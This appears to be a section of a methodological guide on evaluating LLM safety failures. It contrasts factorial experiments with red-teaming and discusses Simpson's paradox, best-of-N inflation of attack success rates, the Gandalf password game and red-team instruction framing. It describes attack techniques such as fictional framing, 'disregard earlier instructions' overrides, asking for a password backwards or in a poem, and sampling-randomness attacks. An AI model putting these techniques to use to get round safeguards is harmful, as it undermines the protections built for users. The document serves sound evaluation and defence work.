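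Chen and colleagues bootstrapped over pairs of scenarios, and most of the 95% intervals for the main effects extend only 2 to 3 points either side of the estimate. Those intervals apply only to these six models. If the six were a random sample of models, which is a rough assumption, the 95% prediction interval for a seventh model would run from about −25 to +33 points for the effect of restricted choice and from about −6 to +36 points for checkpoint framing.

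A team should test differences between models directly. People often wrongly conclude that two models differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. In the component-translation study, the Spanish swap had a significantly larger effect than the Chinese swap on DeepSeek, by 5.8 points, while the two swaps had equal effects on Gemini. But on the requests that both models completed, the gap between the swaps' effects differed by 5.9 points between the models, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 12.4, so the models may not differ. Chen and colleagues tested the differences directly and found highly significant variation between models for both factors and their interaction.

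### Two generations of models

Effects can also change when a developer replaces a model. Twenty-six professional red-teamers wrote 363 pairs of attack prompts. Each pair had a text-only version and a version with an image. Annotators rated the responses of four models and, later, the responses of those models' successors. The table shows the share of ratings above "not at all harmful".

| Models | With image | Text only | Effect of image |
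|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% | −21 → +1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% | −7 → −1 |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% | −2 → −10 |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% | +16 → +2 |

The average effect of the image changed only from −3.5 to −2 points, because the changes in individual models nearly cancelled out. Images made GPT-4o safer, but not GPT-5.

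These results need some caution because the researchers also published a second set of rates for the older models, in which GPT-4o did slightly worse with images (6.7% against 4.3%). The rates in the table agree better with the statistical model the researchers fitted to the ratings.

Changes in the overall rates are harder to interpret than changes in the effect of the image, because different groups of annotators rated the two model generations. A stricter group could raise the overall rate without changing the effect of the image. Changes in the overall rates also depend on the threshold for harm. The share of harmful ratings rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, but the share of ratings that were at least moderately harmful fell from 15% to 13%.

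### When to measure an effect again

A team should repeat the experiment after changing the model, system prompt, reasoning mode or content filter, since any of these can change how a factor affects refusal. It should also repeat the experiment if the baseline failure rate has changed a lot, because the new rate may be close enough to 0% or 100% to limit the measured effect.

The new experiment can be smaller than the first if it covers only the cells behind an important result. It should use the same requests, so the team can compare the two model versions request by request. The team should also keep the old responses and have the same judge label both sets, because a change of judge could otherwise look like a change in the model.

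Detecting a change in an effect between model versions takes a lot of data, because the change is an interaction between the factor and the version.

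## What does a factorial experiment show that red-team sampling does not, and the reverse?

Factorial experiments can show how much each input feature contributes to a model's failures, but only for features the experimenter chose in advance. Red-teaming, in which people or automated systems search for inputs that make a model fail, can find failures that nobody expected. It is less useful for explaining them, because testers change several features at once and focus most of their attempts on whatever seems to work.

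### How red-team samples arise

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets. Twenty treated the work as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They judged a search mainly by its attack success rate, its coverage of that space and the variety of its prompts. Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets, so one team's choices about what to test can affect many later evaluations.

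Each result influences what a tester tries next. If a fictional framing works once, the tester will probably try more fictional framings and drop the approaches that failed. Automated searches can narrow in the same way. *CART* (2026), which describes a system in which one model writes attacks and another judges the results, notes that an early success can lead the search towards similar strategies. According to *AutoPI* (2026), two of the seven strategies in PIMiner, an earlier automated attacker, supplied about 80% of the examples in its prompts. OpenAI's GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. *AutoPI* recommends reporting how many techniques a search covered as well as its success rate.

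Red-team reports often describe successful attacks without saying how many attempts failed. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) looked at nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result with exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four of 328 cases. But the model answered each prompt five times, so readers can't tell what share of its responses were harmful.

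### How selection can reverse a comparison

Suppose a red team makes 2,000 attempts to get harmful answers from a model, half with a fictional framing and half in plain wording. The model complies unsafely in 365 of the fictional attempts and 140 of the plain ones, so fiction looks far more dangerous. But the attempts cover two topics, and the model guards one of them much less well than the other. (The figures are invented.)

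| | Fictional framing | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly guarded topic | 360 of 900 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Well-guarded topic | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All attempts | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |
| Average with equal weight for each topic | 22.5% | 30% |

Within each topic, the fictional framing works less often than plain wording. Its overall success rate is higher only because the testers used it mostly on the poorly guarded topic. They could easily have done this without meaning to, if fiction worked on that topic early on and they kept using it there.

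A factorial experiment would use each framing equally often on each topic, so its expected rates are the averages in the last row. A developer who relied on the red-team totals might train the model to refuse more requests framed as fiction. That would do little to reduce failures on the poorly guarded topic, and the model might start refusing requests for harmless stories.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials* (2019) describes a trial in which 50% of the patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 40% of those who took a placebo. When men and women are analyzed separately, the placebo group has the higher recovery rate in both analyses. The result reverses because the drug and placebo groups contained different proportions of men and women.

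If the red team recorded the topic of every attempt, it could calculate the equal-weight averages afterwards. The result would be less precise because two of the four cells contain only 100 attempts. The corrected difference of −7.5 points has a standard error of about 2.9 points, compared with 1.8 for a factorial experiment with 500 independent attempts in each cell. More importantly, the team can correct only for features it recorded. For example, if the most skilled testers prefer fiction, some of fiction's apparent effect may come from their skill.

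### A game with random defences and chosen attacks

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare a factorial experiment with red-teaming on the same system. Sorokin and colleagues ran combinatorial tests and an evolutionary search on the same models, but they compared how many failures each method found, not how well each explained them.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to combining the two methods. The study collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players of a game in which they tried to make a language model reveal a password. Players chose their own attacks, but the game randomly assigned each player one of three models and one of three tasks, such as general chat or summarising text. It also randomised the order in which players met three of the defences.

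The random assignment allows a fair comparison of those three defences, but not of the attacks. Pfister and colleagues point out that the raw success rates for different kinds of attack are confounded with the model, the defence and the task, so they adjusted the rates to estimate what would happen if players had to use a particular kind. They estimated that telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions would work about 20% of the time in general chat and 50% in summarisation. The difference makes sense, because a model summarising a text should treat it as material to summarise, and an attacker has to make the model follow it as instructions.

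However, the adjustment does not account for the players' skill. It also uses only each player's last prompt at each level, and players moved on once they found the password. A player who failed with four kinds of attack before succeeding with a fifth would add one success for the fifth and no failures for the other four. Assigning the kind of attack at random, as the game did with the models and tasks, would solve both problems.

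### The effect of instructions on a red team

A red team's instructions can also affect its success rate. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways, such as their length and whether they defined harm.

They then varied the instructions in a simulation. They took five templates from real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail. This gave 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set, and an automated procedure refined them for use against five open models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave valid results.

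| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate | How the feature varied |
|---|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | General 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% | Researchers set it |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | Researchers measured it after the rewriting |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | Came with the template |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | Came with the template |

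Feffer and colleagues varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail, and the two interacted. Going from general to specific instructions lowered the success rate by 3.9 points for harm to autonomy and 2.1 points for physical harm, but raised it by 2.0 points for psychological harm. However, each specific instruction named just one harm, such as reproducing a long passage from a copyrighted novel for autonomy, or a request about self-injury for psychological harm. A different example at the same level of detail might have had a different effect. The base requests also varied, because the attacking model wrote its own. General instructions may have succeeded more often partly because they left the model free to ask for milder things.

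The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker. Only two of the five templates had examples, and the split was the same for definitions. The templates also differed in many other ways. One without examples came from an exercise in which professionals tested the security of computer systems, while one with examples asked crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly. To separate the effect of examples from these other differences, an experimenter would have to write versions of each template with and without examples.

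Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters in their replication with a stronger attacking model. When they accounted for other differences between templates, likelihood ratio tests showed no significant effect of examples (P = 0.083) or definitions (P = 0.182). Both effects became highly significant when they didn't account for those differences, but they were then treating thousands of attacks from only five templates as independent evidence about examples. Length and detail had significant effects either way.

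The researchers also conclude that the kind of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. A change of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 1.24 for the kind of harm and 1.31 for the model. This conclusion holds only for the five open models, which had fairly similar success rates. When the researchers added a proprietary model with much stronger defences, the model figure rose to about 5.7. Even so, the experiment gives good reason to publish a red team's instructions along with its success rate.

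### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. Two rates are comparable only if their definitions are compatible and each accurately measures what it is supposed to.

Their main example is a paper in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival. Huang and colleagues generated one response per request for the rival attack but 392 for their own. They then used a scoring model to pick the response most likely to be harmful, and counted a success if that response was harmful. With that many tries, even a weak attack looks strong. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, the chance of getting at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

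Huang and colleagues' attack changes the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models and found that, with one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under most settings. It rose with randomness only when they counted the best of many responses. In another test, they sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues had tested on this model scored 88%, though with a different judge. Much of an elaborate attack's success may therefore come from the number of tries.

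The test requests can also be a problem, because answering them may not break the policy. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities, which they described as prohibited by OpenAI. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in this category and judged that answering only one would clearly break the policy. They considered seven borderline and two acceptable.

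Every cell in a factorial experiment has the same requests, number of tries and scoring rule, so the failure rate is defined the same way in each. But the experimenter could still choose requests that are not really harmful or a judge that makes more mistakes in some cells than in others.

### What a clean result proves

If a red team finds no failures, the model may be safe or the search may have been poor. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one twice the other, to calculate how much finding no failures should change our beliefs.

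Suppose the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and 520 independent prompts produce no harmful responses. The likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{1-0.01}{1-0.005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.07,$$

so the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same clean result hardly changes the odds. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs about 300 prompts if the harm rate is 1%, but about 30,000 if it is 0.01%.

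One harmful response among the 520 is not always strong evidence of a high rate. It raises the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of about 1.5. Between 1% and 0.5%, it favours the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would produce about five harmful responses on average. But a failure that testers can reproduce shows that the model can produce the harmful output, and a clean result gives almost no information about whether it can.

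These calculations assume independent prompts. When a human expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. The strength of the evidence from a clean campaign, one that finds no failures, depends on how often the same procedure would succeed against unsafe and safe models. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a clean campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. If it would succeed against 90% and 85%, the factor is only 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. A red team with a high success rate may therefore reveal little about which models are safe. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a reference model that has the dangerous capability, to measure how often it detects the problem.

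Factorial experiments have similar limits. If a cell has no failures in 520 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.57% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Like a red team's result, this limit applies only to the kind of prompts tested.

### What red-teaming finds that a factorial experiment misses

A factorial experiment cannot detect the effect of a feature that stays the same in every cell. Red-teamers have no fixed list of features, so they can find what Chouldechova and colleagues call "unknown unknowns". Players of the password game asked for the password backwards, a word that rhymed with it, and a poem about it. A researcher planning an experiment on claims of authority and alarming vocabulary might not have thought of any of these.

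Red-teamers can also adapt to a defence. One level of the game combined a strongly worded system prompt, a filter for certain strings of text and a second language model that checked each exchange. Depending on the task, between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached this level still got the password. Pfister and colleagues argue that benchmarks with fixed attacks are too optimistic, because model providers can easily block many of those attacks. A developer who has seen the prompts in a factorial experiment could block them too.

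The two methods also tend to answer different questions. A factorial experiment's main effects are averages, but an attacker needs only one input that works. Suppose a model fails 40% of the time in one of 32 cells and never in the others. Its average failure rate is 1.25%, and each of the five main effects is 2.5 percentage points. The main effects alone would make the model look fairly safe, but publishing the rate in every cell would reveal the weakness.

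The failure rate within a cell is also an average over requests, so it doesn't show how many of them an attacker could get answered by trying repeatedly. If a model always answers the same 20 of 100 harmful requests and refuses the rest, someone who tries each one 50 times will get answers to 20. If it answers every request on 20% of tries, the same person will almost certainly get answers to all 100. An experimenter can also report the share of requests that the model answers at least once over repeated tries.

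Another reason to look beyond averages is that an attack success rate counts a moderately harmful answer and a catastrophic one equally. A red-teamer who notices a hint of a serious failure can switch to investigating it, but an experimenter has to finish the planned runs.

### Using both methods

A team can use red-teaming to find failures, a factorial experiment to explain them, and more red-teaming to look for failures the experiment did not cover.

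1. **Search.** Testers try whatever they like, but record every attempt, including the failures. They also record their instructions and how many times they tried each input.

2. **List candidate factors.** The team first reruns each successful attack several times. If testers send 1,000 different requests that each have a 5% chance of success, about 50 will succeed, but only two or three of those would succeed again on a single rerun. For attacks that do recur, the team lists the features that might matter. For the story and permit described at the start, these could be the fictional framing, the official document, the length of the prompt and the presence of any image. Each feature needs a suitable control, such as an ordinary paraphrase or a blank image.

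3. **Screen the factors.** If the list is long, a small fractional design can narrow it down. The design should include the full combination from the original attack, because the failure may need all of its features at once.

4. **Confirm the explanation.** The team runs every combination of the few remaining factors, with new base requests, wordings and images. Reusing the requests from the successful attacks would exaggerate the failure rate, since the team selected them because they had worked. Harmless twins show whether the same features also affect false refusals. The team chooses the main comparisons and the judge before it collects the responses.

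5. **Search again.** After the developer has tried to fix the problem, new testers look for other failures. Some of them can start without seeing the earlier results, so that they don't simply repeat the first team's approach. Others can see which combinations the experiment covered and look elsewhere. Any new failures go back to the second step.

The team should also keep the important cells of the experiment as a permanent test. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) criticises red-teaming as often episodic, because testers may find a serious weakness in one version of a model and never check for it in the next. A permanent test solves that problem, but a developer may train the model to refuse those particular inputs. The model would then pass the test even if a slightly different story or document still caused the failure, so the team also needs to repeat the open-ended search.
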